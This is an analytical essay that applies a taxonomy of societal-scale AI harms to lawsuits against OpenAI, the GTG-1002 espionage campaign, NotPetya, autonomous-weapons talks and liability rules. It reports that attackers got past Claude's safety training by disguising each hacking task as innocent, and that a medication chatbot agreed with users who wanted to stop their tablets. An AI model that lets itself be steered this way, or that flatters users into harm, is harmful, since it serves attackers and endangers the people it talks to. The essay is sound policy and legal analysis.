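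Neither experiment involved a company, and the sums were tiny. A manager also has lawyers and a reputation to think about, which might make her more careful or just better at not asking. Still, X-corp's managers set a goal for a machine and then did not check whether it was harming users. A board that receives well-being figures every quarter, whether or not it asks for them, can no longer avoid that information. A rule that managers must say specifically what a system may not do to users would prevent them from giving it only a goal.

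### When a warning changes the type

Type 4 harm usually starts as Type 3 harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, describes the same sequence for tobacco, the Ford Pinto and the painkiller OxyContin. Each company set out to make something people wanted, learned that it was harming them and kept selling it.

Harm changes type once a warning reaches someone who can alter or withdraw the product, provided that she believes the warning enough to expect harm and has time to respond. Suppose a tester shows that the medication chatbot agreed with 30 of 50 users who wanted to stop taking their tablets. An engineer at the developer reads the report in March, and the head of product reads it in April. The head of product could switch off medical topics within a week, but she postpones any change until after the autumn launch. Hospital admissions up to the end of April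 are Type 3, and those from May onwards are Type 4.

The hardest part to establish is whether the manager believed the report, since she could have read the warning and honestly thought it mistaken. Her actions after reading it are better evidence than her later account. Someone who doubts a warning might order another test, while someone who believes it and wants to carry on might cancel the next test or route the report through the legal department. The best evidence is a written decision rejecting a fix and giving the reason, because it shows that she took the risk seriously and what mattered more to her.

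Even a document like that can mislead. Grey and Segerie repeat the well-known story that Ford calculated that lawsuits over exploding Pintos would cost less than a recall. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the memo behind the story concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it for a regulator, and it covered cars across the industry and used the government's own figure for the value of a life. Ford may well have known from crash tests that the Pinto's tank was dangerous, but this memo doesn't show that.

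*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with earlier engineering and financial disasters. It argues that people generally knew about the hazards beforehand, and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons, including a culture of "no bad news". At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. The changed assumptions would be very useful evidence for an analyst, because whoever changed them must have seen the test.

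The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is harder to classify. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in weather colder than the rockets' design allowed, but pressure at NASA and its contractor led managers to launch anyway. Kroll and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found that NASA had come to accept degraded conditions as normal because nothing terrible had happened yet. Managers who thought that way heard the warnings but didn't really expect a disaster. Judged by what they believed, the case resembles Type 3, though the engineers would probably classify it as something worse.

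Grey and Segerie list Challenger as an accident and blame a missing O-ring seal. The seal was present but failed in the cold, as engineers had warned it might. An analyst who didn't know about the warnings would have no reason to consider Type 4.

According to Kroll and colleagues, an organisation must not only allow people to raise concerns but also agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that nobody reopens the argument each time. This would also help with classification, because if a company promises to stop at a particular test result and then carries on, an analyst no longer has to guess whether its managers thought the result mattered.

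### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims of strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, as well as claims of wrongful death and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law.

The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nothing ended the conversations. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of a Google product. In October 2025 they added an allegation that the company had twice loosened the model's instructions about suicide, so that it continued conversations it would once have refused. Their lawyers said this changed their theory from reckless indifference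 to intentional misconduct. The case would still be Type 4 in the tree, because the alleged intention was to weaken a safeguard, not to hurt Adam.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms, which required minors to have a parent's consent. It also said his use was unforeseeable. If it was, the answer to the tree's third question is no.

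The 377 flags alone don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam's messages, because software raised the flags and perhaps no employee saw them. The design of OpenAI's moderation system is stronger evidence. Someone anticipated messages like Adam's, since the software was built to find them, and someone decided what would happen when it flagged one. A court would need the records of that second decision.

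One death is also not a societal-scale harm, so the third question has to be about ChatGPT's users in general. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI published the estimate six months after Adam's death, so it doesn't show what the company knew while he was alive. It is more relevant to later deaths, such as that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026 and whose family is also suing. But OpenAI announced changes to the model along with the estimate, and the tree has no place to record them.

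No court has yet tested either side's account. In February 2026, Judge Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, coordinated Raine with other suits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. By 1 December there were 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families say ChatGPT is a product with design defects, while OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from product liability law. This central question was still open at that point.

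A trial might not show what OpenAI foresaw. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines' strict liability theory is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A jury could agree without deciding what anyone at OpenAI foresaw. The two sides might also settle. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that an earlier suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, survived a motion to dismiss and then settled before the court reached the merits.

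### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In newer cases, the parties dispute what happened to a specific warning. Authorities say that on 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after killing her mother and half-brother at home. In April, seven families of people killed or injured sued OpenAI, alleging that it was negligent and that a version of ChatGPT was "dangerously defective" (Michigan Public, 2026).

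NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. The company deactivated the account, and she opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the Canadian police. In thirty further complaints, filed on 2 September, plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image.

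Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision, and denied that public relations played any role. But he accepted that there was a referral decision, which makes the case quite different from one in which nobody read the warning. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That would be harder to argue about an account it had flagged and shut down. The people who made the referral decision were willfully indifferent if they thought an attack was likely and kept quiet for the company's sake, but they made a terrible misjudgement if they thought it was unlikely.

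On the day the new complaints were filed, OpenAI asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the original seven, arguing that British Columbia was a better place to hear them. The court had not ruled when NPR reported this on 2 September. The request concerns where the cases should be heard, so a ruling either way would not determine whether the allegations are true.

The Tumbler Ridge attack, like Adam's death, is below most people's threshold for societal-scale harm, but governments have brought broader cases. On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) say in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled in August. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, had testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and teenage girls. Her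 account is much like the Type 4 pattern, but a settlement seldom establishes what executives believed.

### Careful developers in the same category

Read literally, the tree assigns Type 4 to any developer that expects a substantial risk and builds anyway. It has no question about whether the developer cares about the risk or takes precautions, even though the name "willful indifference" suggests a developer that doesn't care. A laboratory that delays a release for a year to reduce a known danger would therefore be classified the same way as one that conceals the same danger, as long as some substantial risk remains.

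In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a case that comes close to this literal reading. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) devotes much of its opening to the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic has also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

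These statements are uneven evidence of what each company expects from its own products. Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world dates from 2015, years before ChatGPT. Amodei's 25% covers all AI, including his competitors'. The statement to investors looks stronger because falsehoods in such documents can be expensive, but companies also use these documents to list every risk they can think of.

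The groups allege that the companies expect harm, and also that they have no realistic plan to prevent it and no reliable way to control their systems. A careful developer would dispute the second allegation more than anything else in the complaint.

The developers' best defence is that somebody will build this technology whatever they do, so the world is safer with cautious companies in the lead. Anthropic's constitution makes this argument. Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe if it stays in business and a 25% chance if it closes and leaves the field to careless rivals. The risk is substantial either way, so the answer to the third question is yes, but it would be unreasonable to call the company indifferent when it is reducing that risk by five percentage points.

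Critics dispute the second number, the chance of catastrophe without the company. Grey and Segerie describe how one company's decision to cut testing puts pressure on the others to do the same, until all of them invest less in safety than they would like and none has gained much of an advantage. A cautious company can also speed up a race simply by competing well. If the chance of catastrophe without it were really 15%, its presence would add five percentage points. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one. Kroll and colleagues list talk of an "AI race" among the symptoms of a permanent rush culture, although they also reject the debate about existential risk from future AI as a distraction.

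The defence is coherent, and it might be true of one or two companies. But a developer that believes it should want binding rules for everybody. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators and courts punish the ones that cut corners. A company is much harder to believe if it uses the race to justify building and then lobbies against such rules.

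### A question about reasonable care

One way to repair the tree is to ask whether creators who expected a substantial risk of harm, but didn't intend it, took reasonable care to prevent it. Cases where they didn't would be classified as willful indifference, and the rest would form a new type, which could be called accepted risk. This question has to come after the one about intent, since otherwise it would also classify people who intend harm, such as bomb-makers, by how much care they took. The tree would still cover every case, with seven types instead of six.

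X-corp would easily fail this test, because its employees asked for better checks and it never made time for them. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, an analyst who concluded that OpenAI had expected violence would still have to decide whether closing the account was enough. In Raine, the analyst would have to weigh the repeated advice to seek help against the continued conversations.

Courts have far more experience applying "reasonable" than "major" or "substantial", though it is just as vague. They often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. A finding of indifference could also support punitive damages, which usually require something worse than carelessness.

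A more serious problem is that companies can learn to look careful. Kroll and colleagues warn about organisations that perform risk management for its own sake. Grey and Segerie use the term "safety washing" for companies that publicise safety commitments while skimping on testing. Appointing an official critic may not help either, since experiments find that devil's advocates have limited effect when everyone knows their dissent is part of the procedure. An analyst should therefore give most weight to precautions that require the company to give something up. She could check whether the safety team can block a release, and whether it has ever done so.

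For the largest risks, it isn't clear that any amount of care would be enough to count as reasonable. If Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs are right that no reliable method of control exists, the only adequate precaution is to stop. A developer could answer that surgeons perform dangerous operations with imperfect methods when doing nothing would be worse. But a surgeon's patient has usually agreed to the operation, and nobody has asked most of the people a frontier AI system would put at risk.

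## Harm that was intended: criminal and state weaponization

The tree's fourth question is whether the creators intend their technology to harm anyone. If they do, the fifth and last question is whether they are acting primarily for a government. If so, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization. Otherwise it is Type 5, criminal weaponization, and Critch and Russell's examples are terrorism and fighting the police.

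Intended harm can be hard to tell from an accepted side effect. One test is whether the plan would still work if the harm didn't happen. A factory that poisons a river would sell just as many goods if the fish survived. A gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom would earn nothing if the hospital could carry on without the files, so the gang intends the harm even if it only wants money. Spies also intend harm, if losing a secret is a harm, because their plan fails unless somebody loses one.

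Critch and Russell give no stories for these two types, since it is easy to imagine people using AI to cause harm. One of their brief examples is a therapy algorithm that someone alters to traumatise patients. As with the stolen drone program, the type depends on whether the person who altered it counts as a creator. The tree is also inconsistent, because its questions are about creators but its summary of Type 6 is about AI "deployed by states".

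### Most people who misuse a model did not build it

The inconsistency matters because the best-documented misuse is by people who did not build the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people using Anthropic's model, Claude, in these operations included suspected state groups, criminals seeking money, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives.

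Anthropic's report covers only the misuse of Claude, so it can't show how much harm comes from AI that criminals or states develop themselves. Anthropic also says that the cases are its most notable ones, not typical ones, and Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gives no overall figures for misuse.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

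An earlier case is a better test of the tree because outsiders have examined it at length. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

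The group built a framework around Claude Code, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. According to Anthropic, people chose the targets and approved the important steps, at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The group got past the model's safety training by deceiving it about the purpose of the work. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and brought in the authorities.

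Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, but its report did not explain why. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets were ones China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

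The working hours are weak evidence, since they would fit a private company in the same country just as well. The overlap with earlier operations is much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement, according to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complaining of "accusations made without evidence".

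Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said it described things that existing tools could do and left out the technical traces that would help others detect the attackers. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared those traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often people had to intervene and which tasks the AI had really sped up. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its public summary, which had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands in total, often several per second.

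Klein's account made the operation sound less automatic than the headline did. He told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part, but he thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

None of these critics disputed that somebody had misused Claude to break into organisations. They questioned how much the AI had done and whether the culprits worked for China. Only the second question affects whether the case counts as criminal or state weaponization.

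### One campaign, two types

The type depends on whether an analyst treats the creator as Anthropic, which created the model, or the attackers, who created the framework that turned the model into a tool for espionage.

| Question | Anthropic as creator | The attackers as creators |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a unified, accountable group? | Yes | Yes, apparently |
| Did it expect a major impact on society? | Yes | Arguably |
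| Did it expect a substantial risk to society? | Yes | Yes, if it expected a major impact |
| Did it intend harm? | No | Yes |
| Did it act for a government? | Not asked | Yes, if Anthropic is right about China |
| Result | Type 4 | Type 6, or Type 5 if Anthropic is wrong |

Anthropic had good reason to expect this kind of misuse. A month before it detected the campaign, it had reported that Chinese hackers were using its technology against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. "Willful indifference" is still a harsh description of a company that trained its model to refuse such work and shut the attackers out. If we add the question of whether the company took reasonable care, the case might instead count as accepted risk, although a critic could object that the attackers broke into several organisations before Anthropic shut them out.

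The second answer in the attackers' column is uncertain. Spies who plan to copy some files and leave unnoticed may expect no major impact on society. The harm would then be Type 2, bigger than expected, a label that fits deliberate espionage poorly. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted publicity, since a Chinese state group could have used a private model at home where no American company was watching. If she is right, the answer is a firmer yes. A handful of break-ins probably falls short of societal-scale harm, so the table shows how a larger campaign of this kind would be classified.

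The most sensible fix is to run the tree separately for each group whose decisions contributed, such as the model's developer, the people who built a tool on it and the people who used the tool. The analyst then has two or three types for one harm, which is less neat, but she learns both that the developer should improve its safeguards and that a government may have to explain its actions. Whether a court would hold the developer liable for other people's misuse is a separate question.

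Users need their own category because some of them build very little. Okezone's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026), relaying the magazine Bitter Winter, describes how people in China with links to the security, propaganda and religious affairs authorities used Claude in place of a team of analysts. They had it write daily briefings on Catholic leaders, Tibetan Buddhist groups, Falun Gong practitioners and Taiwanese Christians. One user openly said he was an information security officer for the Chinese state. A classification that covered only builders would leave out the government's role in this case.

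### Programs that nobody can take apart

For Type 5, Critch and Russell want developers to release software in a form that criminals can't modify. Suppose a company wants to let the public use its photo-description tool on anything except pictures of people. Even if the company trained the tool without such pictures, the tool might still be able to describe people. The company could add a program that checks each picture and rejects the forbidden ones, but a hacker would remove the check. The remedy is to obfuscate the combined program, which means scrambling its code so that it gives the same answers but nobody can separate the check from the rest.

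Software companies have tried this for decades, but hackers have eventually broken their methods. Critch and Russell therefore turn to a branch of cryptography called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled copy came from.

This is a weaker promise than hiding the check. Barak and colleagues had already proved that no method can hide everything about every program. But Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that efficient obfuscation of this weaker kind is as good as any obfuscation can be, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts.

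In 2023 Critch and Russell called these methods promising but too inefficient to use, and asked whether researchers could speed them up and prove them secure on firmer assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai had largely answered the security question in 2020, in work the paper doesn't cite. Speed is still the obstacle. In one earlier line of research, the scrambled program grew roughly with the fifth power of the original's size, even after an improvement. Ignoring constants, a program of 1,000 steps would grow to 10¹⁵ steps, and one of a billion steps to 10⁴⁵. Newer methods do better in special settings, but no such method is close to working on a large language model.

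Obfuscation wouldn't have stopped GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude on Anthropic's computers, so they had no copy to take apart. They got past its checks by making each task look innocent, and obfuscation protects a check from removal but doesn't make it harder to fool. The method would matter far more for models that anyone can download. For hosted models, the practical defence today is for the developer to monitor use and close accounts. This ended the GTG-1002 campaign, but only after several break-ins.

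### Contractors, proxies and the fifth question

The fifth question is easy to answer if the creator is an army officer or a bank robber, but much harder for the many people in between, who may sell to governments, act on their hints or simply be protected by them.

In *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams*, Shivam describes two such cases from Anthropic's 2026 report. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran an influence operation for hire with about 70 invented news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Of these, 318 were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, and most supported its government's position on mineral deals and on Rwanda. In the other case, a commercial operation analysed social media in Iran and the Persian Gulf and wrote Arabic briefings in the style of government reports.

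Both look like work for a state, but neither a favourable article nor an official-looking format shows who paid. If no government did, the harm is Type 5 by default. An advertising agency that invents newspapers may not have broken any law, so "non-state weaponization" would be a more accurate name for Type 5 than "criminal weaponization".

Investigators could once take sophisticated hacking as a sign that a state was probably responsible, but that clue is disappearing. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage operator who hit more than 20 organisations, and affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters who stole over 2,100 access tokens from 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. It also describes a lone activist with stolen credentials whose campaign would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

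International law has a better-developed test than the tree's "primarily acting on behalf of". Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interprets "control" strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Nicaraguan contras and helped select their targets, but was not responsible for their particular abuses without effective control of the operations in which those abuses happened. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility in 2007.

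Government funding alone does not make hackers state actors under either test. If the government also helps to plan an organised group's general activities, but the hackers choose their own victims, they would probably be state actors under the looser test but not under the strict one. The looser test suits an analyst who wants to know how to stop the group, because the government could pressure it by withdrawing help. The strict test makes more sense if she is about to accuse a government of a specific attack.

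### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. Like ordinary ransomware, it demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock each computer, but paying did not restore the files. Within hours it had crippled Ukrainian banks and ministries, the shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

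When NotPetya spread in June 2017, it looked like ransomware, so it would have been reasonable to classify it as Type 5, criminal weaponization. In February 2018, Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military, which makes it Type 6, state weaponization. Russia denied responsibility.

NotPetya was not AI, but like the Morris worm it is a useful test for the tree. If the allied governments are right, its creators set out to damage Ukrainian society, so the answer to every question in the tree is yes. But we learn little from that about the harm to Maersk. The attackers must have known that foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used M.E.Doc, but nobody outside their unit knows whether they expected NotPetya to shut down ports on other continents. If they expected it and didn't care, they were willfully indifferent to those victims. If they didn't expect it, the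 damage abroad was bigger than expected. Labeling all of the damage Type 6 obscures a failure of containment, which even the attackers' own government would probably like to prevent next time.

The program also spread using a hacking tool that, by most accounts, came from the US National Security Agency and had leaked a few months earlier. An analyst who held the tool's original creators accountable would still classify the harm as Type 6, but would blame the wrong government.

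### Why a state seldom has to answer

A company hit by NotPetya could try to sue Russia, but its case would probably fail at the start. Under state immunity, one country's courts generally won't judge another country's acts of government, although they may hear disputes about its commercial dealings. State immunity applies even to very serious wrongs. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

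American law lets people sue foreign states for some injuries inside the United States, but this has not helped much against hackers abroad. An Ethiopian-born American living in Maryland, who used the name Kidane in court, alleged that Ethiopia had put spyware on his home computer and recorded his calls. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed his claim because the law required the whole wrong to take place in the United States, and this one was planned and launched from abroad. Almost any lawsuit over a foreign state's cyberattack would run into the same problem.

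Contractors are more exposed to lawsuits than the governments that hire them. The Israeli spyware company NSO Group argued that it was immune from a suit by WhatsApp because its customers were governments. A federal appeals court in California rejected that argument in 2021. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut the award to roughly $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting the service. NSO's work for governments would count as Type 6 on the fifth question. An analyst who stopped there might conclude that nobody could be sued and overlook NSO, the only available defendant.

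Prosecutors can also charge officials personally. In 2020 the United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. Merck sought to recover its NotPetya losses from its insurers, who said their policies excluded warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023, and the parties later settled.

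Another government can make a claim directly against the state, and the articles on state responsibility require a state in the wrong to make full reparation. But the injured government has to prove that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it broke an international obligation. For GTG-1002, the breach might be harder to prove than attribution, because no general treaty bans peacetime spying and many international lawyers think spying is not unlawful in itself. The government would also need a court with jurisdiction, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form.

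The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions over NotPetya. In Bovens's terms, these were consequences without a forum, because Russia never had to explain itself to anyone.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could at least settle which uses of AI are wrongful. For over a decade, countries have discussed one on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

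The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, so it may or may not be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument completed by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

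A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. These three are among the states whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover.

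The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to limit the rest. Even if the experts adopt all of this, the convention covers armed conflict, not ordinary policing, surveillance or most espionage. A binding rule would not create a court, but it would give an injured state a clearer breach to complain about than it has now.

### Lawful force in the same category

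Type 6 also includes force that most people would defend. Critch and Russell say that AI deployed by states "in war, civil war, or law enforcement" can easily cause societal-scale harm, and they don't ask whether the state was within its rights. A country that uses armed drones to stop an invasion and an army that uses them to massacre a village both intend harm, so both cases are Type 6.

The law of war does distinguish them. Armies may attack soldiers and military equipment but not civilians as such, and they may not launch an attack they expect to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. An analyst also needs to ask whether the force was lawful, and she can't rely on the answer of the state that used it, since nearly every government says its own attacks are legal.

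Harm from police use of AI is often not Type 6. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, but no one meant to jail an innocent man. If a national police force made the same mistake thousands of times, the answer to the fourth question would be no, and the harm would be Type 3 or Type 4, depending on what the force expected. It would be Type 6 only if the government intended harm, for instance by using the software to round up its critics.

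Williams also had a remedy that Kidane lacked, because he could sue his own police in his own country. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and accepted limits on how officers use face recognition. Such a remedy depends on courts that will rule against the authorities, and such courts are rarest in the countries where police abuse is worst.

### Mediation and shared control

Obfuscation would not stop a state that can build its own advanced AI, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that they have less to offer in this case. Drones that fought only other drones would be a great improvement on present wars, but that technology is close to one that could kill huge numbers of people. Critch and Russell therefore look for ways AI might give states less reason to fight.

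One proposal is mediation, starting with a game in which Bob has the controls but doesn't know the goal, and Alice knows the goal but has no controls. Alice loses points if she writes her own message to Bob, but not if she sends one that an AI assistant suggests. The assistant does well if Bob scores highly and Alice rarely has to write her own messages. In a later version, both players have goals of their own, and the assistant can propose a contract that takes effect if they both accept.

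Language models can now do much of the drafting. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that people in Britain who disagreed about political questions preferred an AI's summary of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time. But they were not negotiating over territory, and neither side had reason to suspect that the other had built the mediator. The paper's own Corrupt Mediator story, in which such software slowly makes governments dependent on it, is a good reason to begin with small disputes.

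The other proposal is for rival states to share control of a powerful AI system so that they don't fight over it. Critch and Russell identify a conflict between getting both sides to agree and treating them fairly. Suppose one country thinks a drought is 80% likely and another thinks it is 30% likely. A mediator suggests that the first country control the system if the drought comes, and the second if it doesn't. The first expects an 80% chance of control and the second expects 70%, so both prefer this to a coin toss. But their actual chances must add up to 100%, so they can't both be right. If the second country's forecast is correct, the first has only a 30% chance of control, compared with 50% under a coin toss.

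Critch's earlier mathematical work found a similar effect in AI systems that serve two parties with different beliefs. If such a system makes the best possible compromise, as judged by each party's own beliefs, it gives more and more weight to the party whose predictions come true. If two countries started with equal weights and put the chance of a drought at 80% and 30%, a drought would raise the first country's weight to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. A government that kept making bad forecasts would gradually lose influence over the system.

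The conflict goes away only if both sides hold the same beliefs, which rival governments seldom do. Shared control is also much further from practical use than mediation. Each side would need to verify that the system follows the agreed rule, and a state that could seize the computers it runs on might not abide by that rule.

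## Matching each type to a liability rule

An injured person may know which of the six types her harm belongs to and still not know whom she can sue or what she would have to prove. But courts grade conduct on a scale that follows much the same order as the tree's later questions. The best-known version is in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state criminal law. It has four levels of fault. Civil law adds a fifth level, at which a defendant can be liable without fault.

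| Level | The defendant's state of mind | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Harm was the aim | Criminal or state weaponization (Types 5 and 6) |
| Knowledge | Practically certain of harm, but it wasn't the aim | Willful indifference (Type 4) |
| Recklessness | Aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and went ahead | Willful indifference (Type 4) |
| Negligence | Unaware of the risk, but should have been aware | Bigger or worse than expected (Types 2 and 3) |
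| No fault | Unaware, and reasonably so | Bigger or worse than expected (Types 2 and 3) |

The match is only an analogy. No court uses the tree, and Critch and Russell designed it for finding risks and choosing precautions. Diffused responsibility is missing from the table because each level describes a single defendant's state of mind. Types 2 and 3 span two levels because the tree's questions are about what the creators expected, while negligence depends on what they should have expected.

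### Dividing the damages when nobody was in charge

When several defendants contribute to one injury, a court can often hold them jointly and severally liable. The injured person may then collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that defendant can try to recover the others' shares. Suppose the medication chatbot causes a patient $100,000 in losses, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the deployer and 40% to the developer. She can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which then has a claim against the deployer for $60,000. If the deployer has gone bankrupt, the developer bears that loss.

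Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the patient would lose the $60,000. Many US states have moved at least partly to this rule. Since 1986, defendants in California negligence cases have each owed only their own share of damages for pain and suffering, but they remain jointly liable for costs such as medical bills.

Neither rule helps a plaintiff who can't show that a particular defendant contributed to the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who was hit in the eye by a pellet and couldn't tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. Neither could, so both were liable.

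In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court heard a case in which any of about 200 companies might have caused the harm. Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had bought. The court let Sindell sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

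Market-share liability might suit some anonymous harms from AI. Suppose criminals use cloned voices to defraud pensioners of $10 million, and any of four companies' software could have produced the recordings. If the companies have 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the market, they would pay $5 million, $3 million, $1.5 million and $500,000.

But DES pills were chemically identical, so sales were a fair estimate of the harm each company had done. One voice-cloning company may block nearly every attempt to copy a stranger's voice while another blocks none. Dividing damages between them by sales would punish the careful company and take away much of its reason to be careful. Courts have mostly refused to apply market-share liability to products that differ in how dangerous they are, and some states reject it altogether.

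Market-share liability also wouldn't help with the flash crash. Sindell's injury presumably came from one company's pills, but she couldn't identify the company. In the flash crash, investigators could identify the main traders, but the damage came from their combined trading, and each firm may have acted sensibly given what it could see. If nobody was careless and no product was defective, there is no liability to divide.

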